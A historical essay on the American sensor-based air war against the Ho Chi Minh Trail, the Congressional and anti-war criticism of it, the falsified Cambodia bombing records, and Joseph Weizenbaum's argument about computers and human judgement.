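The North Vietnamese learned to recognise aircraft dropping sensors. According to one of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, these aircraft dived at a shallower angle than bombers, and the objects they released seemed to fall more slowly. Once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor had landed, they could look for it and destroy it, or avoid it. They could also leave it and play a recording of trucks near it. They drove animals along the trail to set off the seismic sensors, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the devices that detected people by smell.

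Men on foot used simpler methods. A soldier who had walked through Laos described one of them to the Americans. If a guide noticed a sensor, he used hand signals to show the troops where it was, and they went by quickly without talking. The local headquarters was responsible for removing it, since it might be booby-trapped.

The Air Force played a Senate committee a recording from a microphone that had caught in the branches of a tree. A work crew cut down the tree to reach the microphone, which recorded their screams when the tree fell on them.

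The drivers could also exploit the Air Force's timetable. Daytime aircraft tended to return to base late in the afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts. The gunships could not arrive until dark, because their black paint made them easy targets against a pale sky. The North Vietnamese sent convoys through during this gap, particularly in 1971–72. The sensors might detect these trucks, but few aircraft were there to attack them.

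Crews sealed some fuel and other supplies in drums or watertight bags and, instead of sending them by truck, floated them down the Banghiang and Kong rivers at about ten miles a day. Drifting drums made no engine noise and did not shake the ground, so neither kind of sensor could detect them. Aircraft bombed the small dams that kept the water deep, and in the summer of 1970 aircrews reported destroying 54 of the 140 dams on one stretch. The North Vietnamese had repaired all of them by November.

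The biggest gap in the data came from roads without sensors. The Americans could put sensors only along roads they knew about, and in 1971 the strings of sensors covered a small fraction of those. North Vietnamese engineers were building a mile or two of new road a day even at the height of the bombing, and they covered it with trellises of vines, cut branches and potted plants. By January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail under cover, except at stream crossings. If a string detected no trucks, the bombing might have stopped the traffic, or the trucks might have moved to a road without sensors.

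### The people on the trail

The Air Force also estimated that it killed 20,723 people in 1968–69, almost 15 per cent of everyone it believed to be travelling on the trail, running it or defending it. According to Nalty, to reach this figure analysts first assumed that air attack had killed 5 per cent, or 4,295, of the 85,900 soldiers thought to have entered Laos, either directly or by destroying their food and medicine. They then estimated deaths among drivers, gunners and labourers by multiplying the number of bombs dropped on each kind of target by the number of people each bomb was likely to kill.

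That second calculation produced the remaining 16,428 deaths, about four-fifths of the total. More bombing always raised this figure, whether or not anyone was in the area bombed. Nalty calls the result "metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Air Force soon stopped producing it. The 5 per cent figure was also doubtful. Defense Department systems analysts later questioned whether aircraft had killed or wounded even 1 per cent of the soldiers who came through.

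As Nalty describes it, the formula covered North Vietnamese troops and their Lao auxiliaries but not civilians. Yet many of the people on the trail were not soldiers in any ordinary sense. An estimated 40,000 to 50,000 labourers worked there in 1968. Some were North Vietnamese volunteers, and the others were Laotians, most of whom the North Vietnamese had forced to work. Where bombs had cut a road, American aircraft scattered antipersonnel mines specifically to kill or injure the people who came to repair it, which put conscripted villagers at the same risk as army engineers.

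Some villagers had also stayed in the area. Some lived beside the Banghiang, a river that American aircraft bombed, and were friendly enough to the Americans that they once pulled a fuel drum out of the water and gave it to a CIA reconnaissance team. The rules that kept bombs away from known villages did not protect these villagers when they were in a field or on a path.

No reliable count of the civilians killed along the trail seems to exist, and the sensors could not have provided one. In 1969 the Air Force planned a test in which microphones would help direct attacks on columns of marching men. Analysts would then judge the effect by listening for the screams of the wounded or the shouts of medical teams. They would have counted a scream as a success whether it came from a soldier or a civilian. The Air Force dropped the plan that June, mainly because it did not know where the foot trails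 were.

### A system that marked its own work

Many of the people who supplied the figures had a reason to want them high. The commander of one special operations unit said forward air controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear". Commanders needed good results because President Richard Nixon was withdrawing American troops and relied on the bombing to hold off an attack during the withdrawal. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, asked in 1969 whether the bombing was working and received contradictory answers. He accepted the favourable one, which fitted the plan to withdraw.

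Counts of anti-aircraft guns show how inaccurate the claims could be. The Air Force reported destroying or damaging 750 guns along the trail in 1969–70 and concluded that the enemy had replaced almost his entire stock. At the end of the season, its own intelligence found about 150 more guns in action than at the start. The pilots had probably hit far fewer guns than they thought, although North Vietnam might have replaced all 750 and added another 150. Analysts had no equally good check on the truck claims. They mostly compared estimates with one another, and several of these came from the same sensors and aircrews.

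Counting trucks also distracted the staff from the campaign's purpose. General Jones, the Seventh Air Force's former vice commander, said the campaign could have been "100 percent successful and killed zero trucks" if the supplies had stopped arriving. The CIA wanted to judge the bombing by what enemy forces in South Vietnam could still do, and dismissed other measures as a "numbers game". It argued that if those forces could fight when they chose, the bombing was at most an inconvenience.

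The CIA's test was better, but it was still hard to apply. Communist troops in parts of the South went hungry in 1969, and Jones believed that the bombing had prevented another large offensive that year. But they had also used up men and supplies in their 1968 attacks, and ground troops had captured some of their stores. A Defense Department review could not establish whether the enemy lacked the supplies to attack or was saving them until the Americans had gone.

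On 30 March 1972, North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam with tanks and artillery. Some of the tanks had come down the whole length of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and the sensors had not detected them. The sensors had shown a sharp fall in truck traffic after January, which would have looked like good news. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the Air Force had missed so much traffic. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, replied that much of it had probably used roads the Americans did not know about. He thought the sensors had worked, but that his colleagues had wrongly assumed they covered the road network.

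Some analysts read the invasion as a sign that the bombing had succeeded. Colonel Herman Gilster, who had studied the campaign for the Air Force, suggested that North Vietnam might have attacked because its stocks in the South were about to run too low. Momyer had already taken the quiet spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing worked. If a lull and an invasion both count as evidence of success, it is hard to see what would count as failure. Gilster's explanation may still be partly right, but the size of the attack makes it hard to believe that only 12 per cent of the previous year's cargo got through.

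Nalty concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. It made the war more expensive for North Vietnam and affected when its forces attacked, but not whether they kept fighting. He blames the forest, the weather, unsuitable weapons, the Americans' poor knowledge of the roads and the North Vietnamese ability to put off a battle until they had enough supplies. He thought the airmen had spent almost five years trying "to do the impossible". He did find sensors useful at Khe Sanh, where the attackers had only a few ways to approach the base and the Americans knew them.

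## What did Congress and the anti-war movement object to?

Congress paid for the sensors for almost four years before anyone attacked the programme on the Senate floor. On 6 July 1970 William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin known for exposing military waste, told his colleagues that the Pentagon had spent about $2 billion on an "electronic battlefield" that most congressmen had never heard of. The Congressional Record (1970) reprinted his speech a week later, with the articles he had used.

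Proxmire spoke mostly about money. Business Week had reported that the cost might reach $20 billion within ten years, four times what the country had spent on the C-5A, a transport aircraft notorious for its overruns. Congress was supposed to approve each major weapon as a separate item, but it had never approved this one that way. Proxmire expected the price to climb because complicated electronics had been a major cause of delays and overruns in other weapons. The equipment was also fragile, and the military had abandoned one infrared night viewer because it could not survive handling in the field.

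One of Proxmire's comparisons was misleading. He said that research spending had grown more than 25 times in a year, from $3.5 million to $82.8 million, but he was comparing one agency's budget for sensor studies with the total for all the services and agencies. A trade report that he had printed in the Congressional Record put the first year's total at $75.8 million, so research spending had grown by about 9 per cent. Spending on equipment did rise steeply, from $192.6 million in the 1967 financial year to $524 million in 1969, though the same report showed it falling to $214.1 million in 1970.

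Proxmire also said that the system "cannot discriminate between enemy soldiers and women and children". He warned that aircraft might wipe out whole villages by scattering explosives around them, and that nobody would control those explosives afterwards, so they could threaten civilians for years. The warning about whole villages came almost word for word from Product Engineering, a trade magazine.

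His argument conflates mines with sensors. The charge of indiscriminate killing fits mines completely, but a sensor only sends a signal, and in 1970 an officer still had to decide how to respond. Whether a sensor led to indiscriminate killing depended on what else that officer knew and how careful he was.

Proxmire wanted public hearings before Congress spent any more on the programme. He did not ask the Senate to cancel it, and he said it might prove a good investment. He had already sent Defense Secretary Laird seven questions, including one about how well the sensors had worked in combat.

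### A secret in the public record

Barry Goldwater replied the next day, while speaking for an amendment to end the draft. He argued that the army could manage with volunteers partly because of the electronic battlefield. He said the subject was "so highly classified" that even the Armed Services Committee had not been able to hold hearings on it, but since Proxmire had "sprung it", he could mention it too. A Washington newspaper reported that Goldwater had chided Proxmire for weakening the secrecy around a new weapon.

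On 13 July Proxmire demanded that Goldwater withdraw the remark. He said that everything in his speech had come from published sources and that he refused on principle to accept classified documents. His best source was Westmoreland's speech of October 1969, which Goldwater had put into the Congressional Record.

Goldwater's remark supported Proxmire's main complaint, because it meant that the committee responsible for approving weapons had not examined this one. Senator Stuart Symington, a senior member of the committee, said he had first learned of the barrier from a weekly magazine in 1966 or 1967, and that the chairman had told him it had never come before the committee. Symington obtained a briefing, after which another senator said it was a pity that Rube Goldberg, the cartoonist of absurd machines, was not around to draw the barrier. At a later meeting, a general told senators that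 the matter was too secret to discuss even behind closed doors.

Secrecy about how the sensors worked had a military purpose, since a truck driver who understood them could avoid or fool them, but that purpose did not justify hiding the total cost from the committee.

Goldwater also revealed details of the secret system. According to a 1972 article in the student newspaper Oregon Daily Emerald, he soon afterwards praised the equipment for helping American airmen and ground forces in Laos. When Proxmire reminded him that the United States was not supposed to have troops there, Goldwater corrected himself, then volunteered that "the real guts" of the system was in Thailand and that it was used on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

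### The hearings of November 1970

John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, promised Proxmire answers and set up a subcommittee. Howard Cannon chaired it, and the other members were Goldwater and Daniel Inouye. The committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971) records hearings on 18, 19 and 24 November, which were closed.

Most of the witnesses were officers who had used or managed the sensors, including Major General John Deane, who ran the Defense Communications Planning Group, and Major General Ellis Williamson, who had commanded the 25th Infantry Division. They laid several sensors on the table for the senators to inspect. Goldwater asked whether one of them beeped at regular intervals. Deane said that it beeped only when it detected something, but that there was so much disturbance in the room that it kept going off. The sensor was reacting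 to the people at the hearing, which gave some support to Proxmire's argument.

Goldwater made his comparison with gunpowder before the first witness spoke. The officers agreed with him. They said the sensors had helped at Khe Sanh, made harassment fire more accurate and saved American lives by warning of attacks. Williamson recalled a base where the cooks helped kill about 78 attackers in one night and then served a hot breakfast on time. The senators also heard about a second night of fighting that left so many dead that an officer sent for two extra bulldozers to bury them.

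These stories are good evidence that sensors could protect a base, but they do not settle Proxmire's question about civilians, because there was little doubt about who was attacking an American camp at night.

Deane admitted that an officer could not tell from the sensors who was there, unless a microphone picked up voices and somebody could judge from the conversation that the speakers were enemies. Otherwise the officer had to know where his own side's forces were and use his best judgement. Deane said of the commanders he had known that "if they had doubts, they would not fire."

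This was the clearest official statement that people, not sensors, made the decision, but it was a weak guarantee. Knowing where friendly troops were could stop an officer from shelling them but would not help him recognise a farmer. The farmer was protected only if the officer had doubts, which was less likely in a free-fire zone.

The subcommittee's director of investigations, Ben Gilleas, asked Major Jerry Hudson, a former marine intelligence officer at Khe Sanh, whether false alarms had caused much trouble. Hudson said that they had for the people who interpreted the signals, but that the military now called a false alarm a "non-targetable activation". The new term was accurate in one sense, since a sensor that detected a buffalo had worked as designed, but it made a mistake about the target sound like a routine category of data.

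The senators also heard about plans for other countries. Deane told Stennis that the military would need something new for England, because the chalk just below the surface would weaken the vibrations that seismic sensors detected. Proxmire had asked whether the United States would need such a system after the war, and the officers evidently thought it would.

According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, the senators said little about how the system distinguished friend from foe. The subcommittee went further than Proxmire had on money, concluding that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion for the programme, although the Pentagon had not spent all of it.

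### What did it cost?

In August 1970 Proxmire had asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into the programme. GAO's *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, sent to him in 1971, gave a figure about half the subcommittee's.

| Source | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proxmire, July 1970 | About $2 billion | Research, equipment, test ammunition and money from other sources |
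| Stennis, in reply | No more than $1.685 billion | The programme so far |
| Senate subcommittee | $3.25 billion | Money appropriated, some of it unspent |
| GAO, 1971 | $1.4 billion, plus $219.7 million for 1971 | The Defense Communications Planning Group's sensors and related munitions, from 1967 |

Proxmire had quoted the $3.25 billion in the Senate in March 1971, so the auditors explained why their figure was lower. They had defined the electronic battlefield more narrowly, counting only what the Planning Group developed for Southeast Asia. They left out night-vision equipment that the services had developed separately and the army's computer systems, including TACFIRE for the artillery and the Tactical Operations System for commanders. The GAO did not list the costs of these items, so it is unclear whether they explain the whole gap of about $1.6 billion.

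Neither definition was obviously wrong. The GAO's figure was better for estimating the price of the sensor network in Laos, but a figure that included the army's computers was more relevant to concerns about the automated army that Westmoreland had forecast. Even for the sensors, the GAO's total was incomplete, because it excluded the pay of more than 2,000 Americans who worked on them in Southeast Asia.

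The auditors also described how Congress had voted for the money without seeing the programme as a whole. The funds were in the army, navy and air force budgets, but the services could release them only with the Planning Group's permission. The arrangement let the Planning Group put a device into production as soon as it worked, and most items took 15 to 21 months to develop, compared with the usual six years or so. The GAO thought the group had done well, with few false starts.

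The auditors' figures also suggest that Proxmire's worry about fragile equipment was becoming outdated, at least for the sensors. In 1968 a hand-placed seismic detector cost $1,165 and lasted 45 days, or about $26 a day. An improved model cost $825 and lasted 60 days, or about $14 a day.

The GAO declined to judge whether the sensors were worth the money. It thought they had probably saved American lives and destroyed enemy supplies, but it could not establish how many or how much. Commanders rarely had an immediate and reliable report of what their fire had hit. The auditors considered an objective evaluation impossible and left the decision about buying more sensors to Congress and the president.

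Proxmire had also asked whether the government might use sensors on Americans. The GAO thought they were too bulky and expensive for most police work but suited places where any movement counted as unfriendly. It noted that the Border Patrol was already using them along parts of the Mexican border. An empty stretch of border or a base's perimeter met that condition, but much of South Vietnam did not, because civilians moved through it too.

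### False targets in Cambodia

In 1973 another letter to Proxmire, from Hal Knight, led to an inquiry into false bombing records. Knight was a former Air Force major who had supervised crews at the Combat Skyspot radar site at Bien Hoa, near Saigon. In July he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about the B-52 raids on neutral Cambodia that President Nixon had secretly ordered in March 1969. Symington was by then the committee's acting chairman.

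The deception depended on the way Combat Skyspot worked:

1. The B-52 crews received a briefing for a target in South Vietnam, near the border. The pilots and navigators were told privately to expect different instructions from the ground.
2. A courier brought Knight the real coordinates, in Cambodia, and the radar crew entered them into the computer.
3. The controllers directed the bombers to the release point in the usual way.
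4. Knight burned the papers from the run and reported a strike on the target in South Vietnam.

The true results went to a few officials through a separate channel. The Air Force still had to account for the bombs and fuel in a routine report, so the false coordinates entered the ordinary computer files alongside genuine ones. A search of those files for early raids on Cambodia would have found none. In 1973 the Pentagon gave the committee a list that showed no B-52 strikes in Cambodia before May 1970, although there had been more than 3,600 flights by then.

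Weizenbaum later used this episode as an example of computers deceiving their users. In Knight's account, though, the computer at the radar site calculated correctly for the real target, and a man then wrote down a false one. The Pentagon's computers stored the false information they received and made the lie more convincing, because a printed list of thousands of strikes looked like a complete record and few readers had any other way to check it.

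Radar bombing also made the secret easier to keep. Because the crews followed a controller's directions, most of the men on board did not need to know which country was below them. The officials who chose the targets could therefore redirect a bomber with the help of only a few people.

Officials defended the secrecy by saying that public acknowledgement would have forced Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, to object to raids he was prepared to tolerate. They also said that some senior members of Congress had known. They described the two sets of reports as a security measure, but the practice had misled the Senate committee responsible for overseeing the armed forces, including its acting chairman.

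### Could the machines tell who was there?

Critics outside Congress often went further than Proxmire and described computers that chose their own victims. Arthur Kanegis did so vividly at the Vietnam Veterans Against the War's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971), three days of public hearings in Detroit at which veterans testified about what they had seen and done. Kanegis, who was not a veteran, worked for National Action/Research on the Military-Industrial Complex (NARMIC), a project of the Quaker American Friends Service Committee.

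He told a story about an "earthman" who leaves his hut at night to meet five comrades in the forest. Nearly all the equipment in it was real or in development, but the story gives computers decisions that people were making at the time:

| Step | In Kanegis's story | In practice, early 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors feel the man's steps, hear his voice, smell him and register his "hoe or a gun" | Sensors could do all of this, though the network in Laos mainly followed trucks |
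| Identify | An IBM 360 decides that the men's mission is dangerous | The IBM 360 at Nakhon Phanom sorted signals, and officers interpreted them |
| Choose | The TACFIRE computer selects a response | TACFIRE was still in development, and its designers meant it to make recommendations to an officer |
| Authorise | Nobody does | Officers approved strikes, sometimes under permission that others had given in advance |
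| Aim and release | Computers steer two aircraft and release a laser-guided bomb | Computers calculated the aim, and crews flew the aircraft and usually released the bombs |

Kanegis said that he was describing the Pentagon's plans for the 1970s and that its use of the systems had so far been largely experimental. The story was not absurd as a forecast, since it followed Westmoreland's speech, which Kanegis quoted. But an audience could easily have taken it as an account of what was already happening in Laos.

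The detail about the hoe was better founded, since magnetic sensors did respond to farm tools. This criticism applied as much to an officer at a sensor receiver as to an IBM 360.

NARMIC brought its research to a wider public in 1972 with *The Automated Air War*, a slide show with a script that local groups could present themselves. It explained the sensors, aircraft and cluster bombs, and named companies that made them. The slides helped people who had never heard of Igloo White understand how its parts fitted together. But the title encouraged the same confusion between a war that used a lot of automatic equipment and one that ran by itself.

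The Oregon Daily Emerald imagined ways a fully automatic system could go wrong. A programming error might wipe out a neutral village, or the system might fail to recognise a surrender flag because nobody had programmed it to. The article also pointed to Pentagon-funded research on artificial intelligence. A robot at Stanford could pick out wooden blocks and kick them over, and one at MIT could tell faces apart. These machines were a long way from recognising a guerrilla in a forest, but the Emerald doubted that the Pentagon was funding them without a purpose.

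Army officers answered that the computers were meant to help soldiers. Brigadier General Wilson Reed, whose article Proxmire had reprinted in the Congressional Record, wrote that the army's new systems "do not do the soldier's thinking for him". He said they spared the soldier the drudgery of rethinking procedures that experienced officers had already worked out. This was a fair description of a machine that calculated a gun's aim, but it was less reassuring when the task was identifying targets, because a procedure fixed in advance could not take account of the particular people in front of the sensor.

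Another article in Proxmire's collection, from Army magazine, conceded that it was very difficult to identify an enemy who mixed with the local people and used them as cover. It claimed that the new equipment was making the army better at this, but did not explain how. The critics and the army's own experts largely agreed about the difficulty, and disagreed mainly about whether officers could be trusted to allow for what the sensors could not show.

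### Distance and conscience

A second argument was that remote weapons made killing too easy. The Oregon Daily Emerald made this point through satire, suggesting that with satellite links the army could drive a command post from one shopping centre to the next, so that members of the public could listen to a man walking through the jungle and then order the strike that would kill him.

In this fantasy, a person gives the order. The complaint is that he does so without any risk and without seeing what happens. That complaint could be sound even if computers never chose a target and an officer approved every strike.

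General Williamson answered this kind of criticism by saying that the army was making unusual efforts to keep young Americans from having to fight "toe-to-toe, eyeball-to-eyeball" against an enemy who might outnumber them. His reply addressed the safety of American soldiers, but the critics were asking about the people the army was firing at.

Distance also affected the people who made the equipment. The Harvard Crimson's *A Shoppers Guide to Space Age Weapons*, published in May 1972, listed companies around Boston that supplied the air war, including a Dorchester factory that made parts for bomb fuses. Most of the women who worked there, the guide reported, did not know what they were making, so they could hardly object to its use.

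In the late 1960s, programmers in New York founded Computer People for Peace, which published a newsletter called *Interrupt* and urged colleagues to ask what their work was for. The group wanted the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, to oppose the war. The society's members voted against letting it take positions on political questions. They believed that it existed to advance computing and that members could protest as private citizens.

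That was a reasonable rule for a society whose members disagreed about the war, but it did not settle what an individual programmer should do. At the association's anniversary dinner in 1972, Edmund Berkeley, one of its founders, told members who worked on weapons to quit their jobs, and some of the audience walked out.

The Jason scientists, unlike the fuse workers, knew what they were designing. The Berkeley branch of the group that published the magazine *Science for the People* interviewed several of them for *Science Against the People* (1972), a pamphlet about the barrier study and other secret work. The branch's members argued that the scientists had lent their skill and prestige to the war while keeping the respectability of university life, and they wanted colleagues and students to confront them. Protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University that spring, and in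 June others in Paris stopped Murray Gell-Mann, a Jason and Nobel laureate, from lecturing.

In their defence, some of the Jasons who replied said that they had wanted to end the bombing of North Vietnam, which fits what Deitchman remembered. Some thought that they could do more good by advising the government privately than by denouncing it. Others distinguished between giving technical advice and deciding how to use it.

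The scientists' wish to end the bombing is believable as a motive, although their plan relied on bombing in Laos. It is hard to test whether private advice did more good, because the advice was secret. The distinction between advice and decisions is weakest for this study, because the scientists had proposed a complete system, including the weapons and the number of flights.

### A war that voters could not see

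Opponents also feared that automation would let a government keep fighting after the public had turned against the war. The draft and American deaths had made voters pay attention, and fighting with sensors and aircraft required fewer draftees and led to fewer American deaths.

*The Air War in Indochina* (1972), a Cornell University group's study edited by the physicist Raphael Littauer and the political scientist Norman Uphoff, made the most thorough case for this. Using public information, the group estimated that American aircraft had dropped about six million tons of munitions on Indochina by the end of 1971, roughly three times what the United States dropped in the Second World War. People in Indochina were still being bombed on a huge scale even as the number of American troops fell. The group argued that this kept the war's burden on Americans light enough for many of them to stop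 noticing it.

The study sensibly treated sensors as one part of this much larger air war, since most of the bomb tonnage did not depend on a sensor signal. Its argument also did not require computers to be in charge, because a president could use aircraft to fight more quietly whether crews found their targets by eye, by radar or from a printout.

Officials replied that Nixon had promised to bring the troops home, and that air power protected those who remained while South Vietnam's army took over the fighting. They saw replacing soldiers with aircraft as a way to end American involvement, while the Cornell group saw it as a way to prolong the war. Both descriptions could be true, because fewer Americans were dying and the bombing continued.

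Goldwater had similarly cited the electronic battlefield as a reason for ending the draft. The GAO found less support for the idea than he or the critics might have expected. Sensors seemed to let commanders use their men more efficiently in combat areas, but the auditors saw no sign that the armed forces as a whole would need fewer people.

The hidden budget affected voters more directly. The Oregon Daily Emerald pointed out that the programme had no line of its own in the budget, no main contractor and no published timetable. Without an estimate or schedule, nobody could show that it was over budget or late. The article treated this as a deliberate strategy, but the GAO's account suggests that haste was at least part of the reason, since McNamara had set up the Planning Group to get results quickly. Voters and most of their representatives did not know about the programme, so they could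 not judge it.

### Who profited?

The Product Engineering article in the Congressional Record observed that potential campaign contributors knew more about the electronic battlefield than Congress or the taxpayers did. It listed dozens of firms with contracts and reported that more than 800 contractors attended a classified briefing on the programme's future in January 1970, in a government auditorium near Washington. The organisers turned away nearly twice that number.

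Honeywell, a Minneapolis company best known for its thermostats, became the main target of protest. It made Gravel mines, and in November 1968 it won a $49.8 million contract for a newer antipersonnel mine that aircraft scattered from cluster-bomb dispensers. It also made cluster bombs that threw out steel fragments or pellets. Opponents had a clearer case against these mines and bombs than against sensors, because people could see the harm the weapons did without understanding computers.

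The activist Marv Davidov and others started the Honeywell Project in Minneapolis in late 1968. They wanted Honeywell to stop making cluster bombs and switch to civilian products without laying off its workers. Some protesters bought shares so they could speak at company meetings. In April 1970, so many protesters attended the annual meeting, with a large crowd outside, that the chairman, James Binger, closed it after about 15 minutes.

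Honeywell's managers argued that an elected government should decide which weapons the country needed and that a company should not overrule it by refusing to supply them. The principle has some force, since few people would want defence firms to set foreign policy. But it depends on elected representatives having examined the weapons, and Proxmire complained that Congress had been kept uninformed about the programme they belonged to. A company could also decline a contract without dictating policy.

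Contractors plainly wanted the work, and many profited from it, but the charge that profit drove the programme was harder to prove. McNamara had ordered the barrier because the bombing of the North was failing, before most of these contracts existed. Commercial interest better explains why the electronic battlefield had so many supporters by 1970 than why it began.

Charles Pillsbury, a member of a prominent Minneapolis family, bought 100 Honeywell shares in 1969 after learning about the company's fragmentation bombs. He asked for its list of shareholders and its records on munitions, and sued when Honeywell refused. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court sided with the company because Pillsbury had bought the shares to press his political views and had shown no concern for their value as an investment.

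## What was Joseph Weizenbaum's argument, and how was it answered?

While the protesters at Honeywell wanted a company to stop making particular weapons, Joseph Weizenbaum objected to how the people running the war thought, which he believed computers had made worse. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976, a year after the war ended. Most of it is not about Vietnam, but some of its most serious examples come from the war.

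Weizenbaum left Germany as a boy in 1936 and spent most of his career at MIT, where he became what an obituary quoted by Edge called a "heretic" among computer scientists. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for MIT's student newspaper, he told ben-Aaron (1985) that he had helped design the first computer banking system in the United States. He never wondered about its social effects at the time because he was enjoying the technical problems so much. The civil rights movement and the Vietnam War changed his attitude. He also kept thinking about how German academics had behaved under Hitler, and felt he could not sit by while his own university behaved the same way. That comparison helps explain the anger in his book, which several reviewers disliked.

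### What ELIZA taught him

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It worked from a script, a set of rules for one kind of conversation. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who draws patients out by repeating their own statements. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here," for example, the program, which had no information about what a boyfriend is, swapped the pronouns and returned the sentence.

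In his introduction to the book, which Computers and People reprinted, Weizenbaum described three reactions to his program that shocked him. Some psychiatrists thought such a program could be developed into a treatment, and one group imagined a computer handling several hundred patients an hour. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after typing a few lines to it. Many people also believed he had shown how to make computers understand language in general, although he had written that no general solution was possible.

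The last of these reactions matters most for Vietnam. Weizenbaum concluded that even educated people make "enormously exaggerated attributions" to technology they do not understand, and that public decisions based on such beliefs are often wrong. An officer who trusted a printout simply because it came from a computer would make the same mistake.

These stories are only anecdotes, and people may have been less deceived than Weizenbaum thought. The geneticist Lederberg asked in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* whether ELIZA's users were really confused. Some of them may have found the exchange useful while knowing that they were talking to themselves.

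### The steps of the argument

Weizenbaum's argument runs through the whole book and goes roughly like this:

1. A computer can decide, in the sense of working out an answer from rules. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on things that nobody can calculate, such as compassion.
2. People form that judgement by living human lives, which a computer cannot do.
3. Programmers build large programs piece by piece over many years, until no one fully understands them. The people who rely on the answers usually understand even less.
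4. Someone who does not know how a program reached its answer has no basis for challenging it. He defers to the program, his colleagues do the same, and none of them feels responsible for the result.
5. People should therefore keep some tasks for themselves, even if computers become able to do them.

The Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* calls the book's distinction between deciding and choosing crucial, though the two words overlap in everyday English. The Hamlet Evaluation System, for example, used a formula to rate a hamlet B or C, which was deciding in Weizenbaum's sense. Whether to drop bombs near the families who lived there was a choice. An officer who bombed the hamlet just because it was rated C would have let the formula replace that choice.

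Replying to a critic in *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to a passage in his book where he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. But he thought that a computer, however intelligent, would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be "alien" to some human affairs.

The five steps combine two independent objections. One is that a computer lacks the experience that some judgements need. The other is that people stop taking responsibility when they rely on a program they cannot follow. A short, clear program that anyone could check might still be unfit to choose a bombing target, and an incomprehensible program could do damage even in a job that needs no compassion, such as keeping a bank's records.

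The scope of Weizenbaum's conclusion is harder to determine. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan listed the kinds of research that Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up: tools "that represent an attack on life itself", substitutes for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Buchanan objected that almost anything interesting enough to be useful in the next century would have unforeseeable effects or could help someone attack life.

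A computer that chose people to bomb would presumably count as an attack on life under Weizenbaum's guideline, but so would a rifle, so the guideline is a reason to object to weapons in general. Weizenbaum needed his points about judgement and responsibility to object to the computer in particular.

### How he used the war

Weizenbaum thought that people had come to equate reason with logic, and so treated human conflicts as puzzles with a correct solution. He wrote in his introduction that even "murderous wars" now looked like problems for "hordes of professional problemsolvers".

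Weizenbaum supported his argument with a passage from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt about the officials who made and carried out Pentagon policy. She wrote that they were proud of being rational, looked for formulas, preferably in mathematical-sounding language, that would make political events as predictable as physics, and calculated when they should have judged. Weizenbaum clearly owed a debt to Arendt, since his book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, uses the same contrast.

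But the officials Arendt described did the calculating themselves, and they could have done it with pencil and paper. If she was right, people could lose the habit of judging even when no computer is involved.

The Jason scientists were another of Weizenbaum's examples. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on his book of the same name, summarises his complaint that the scientists, who wanted to stop the bombing, did not think it enough to oppose it on moral grounds and instead proposed the widespread use of landmines. The summary leaves out the bombing in Laos that the barrier plan also relied on.

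The scientists' report on the bombing of North Vietnam supports Weizenbaum's main point. It argued that the bombing had not worked, and a reader could accept all of it and still favour a bombing campaign that did work. Some of the scientists may well have had moral objections but kept them back because they guessed, reasonably, that McNamara was more likely to listen to a technical case. This left them in a weak position when the Air Force later said that their sensors were making the bombing of Laos more effective, because they had given the government no reason to stop an effective campaign.

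Weizenbaum used this example to criticise scientists who saw a moral question but answered a technical one instead. No computer had to choose anything in it.

Weizenbaum's most quotable evidence came from Admiral Thomas Moorer, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when the Senate learned of the false records of the Cambodia bombing. According to Weizenbaum, Moorer complained that officials had become slaves to their computers, and Weizenbaum largely accepts this. In his account, leaders used computers to deceive others and then found that they had been deceived too.

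The documents suggest instead that senior Pentagon officials planned the deception. Time's *The World* describes a secret memorandum of 20 November 1969 from General Wheeler, Moorer's predecessor, which Defense Secretary Laird initialled. It recommended that 41 B-52s bomb Cambodia while others bombed cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos, so that there would be "a credible story for replies" to questions. If Moorer meant that computers were to blame for the false records, he was wrong, although an official who did not know of the plan could have sincerely believed it.

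Weizenbaum also wrote about speech recognition research that the Advanced Research Projects Agency was funding. He said that the project's chief sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". This was a claim about what the Pentagon hoped for, and it is weak evidence of what would follow, because a person still has to give the spoken orders that such a computer can understand.

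### McCarthy: blame the assumptions

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and had named the field, wrote the best-known attack on the book. He circulated a draft in the spring of 1976. Weizenbaum answered it on 16 April, and McCarthy replied two days later.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy agreed on more than their tone suggested. McCarthy accepted that computers should not do some things, but only because nobody should do them. On this view, if bombing a village is wrong, it is wrong whether a person or a computer picks the village. Weizenbaum agreed that nobody should do such things, but he thought some worthwhile tasks were also fit only for people. His main example was psychotherapy. He feared that a patient who talked to a machine would come to see himself as an object, whether or not his symptoms improved.

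Their disagreement applies awkwardly to bombing, because few people would call choosing a target worthwhile in the way that therapy is. Someone who thought the whole air war was wrong could accept McCarthy's principle without needing Weizenbaum's. Weizenbaum's extra condition matters to people who believe that some attacks are justified and want to know who should choose them.

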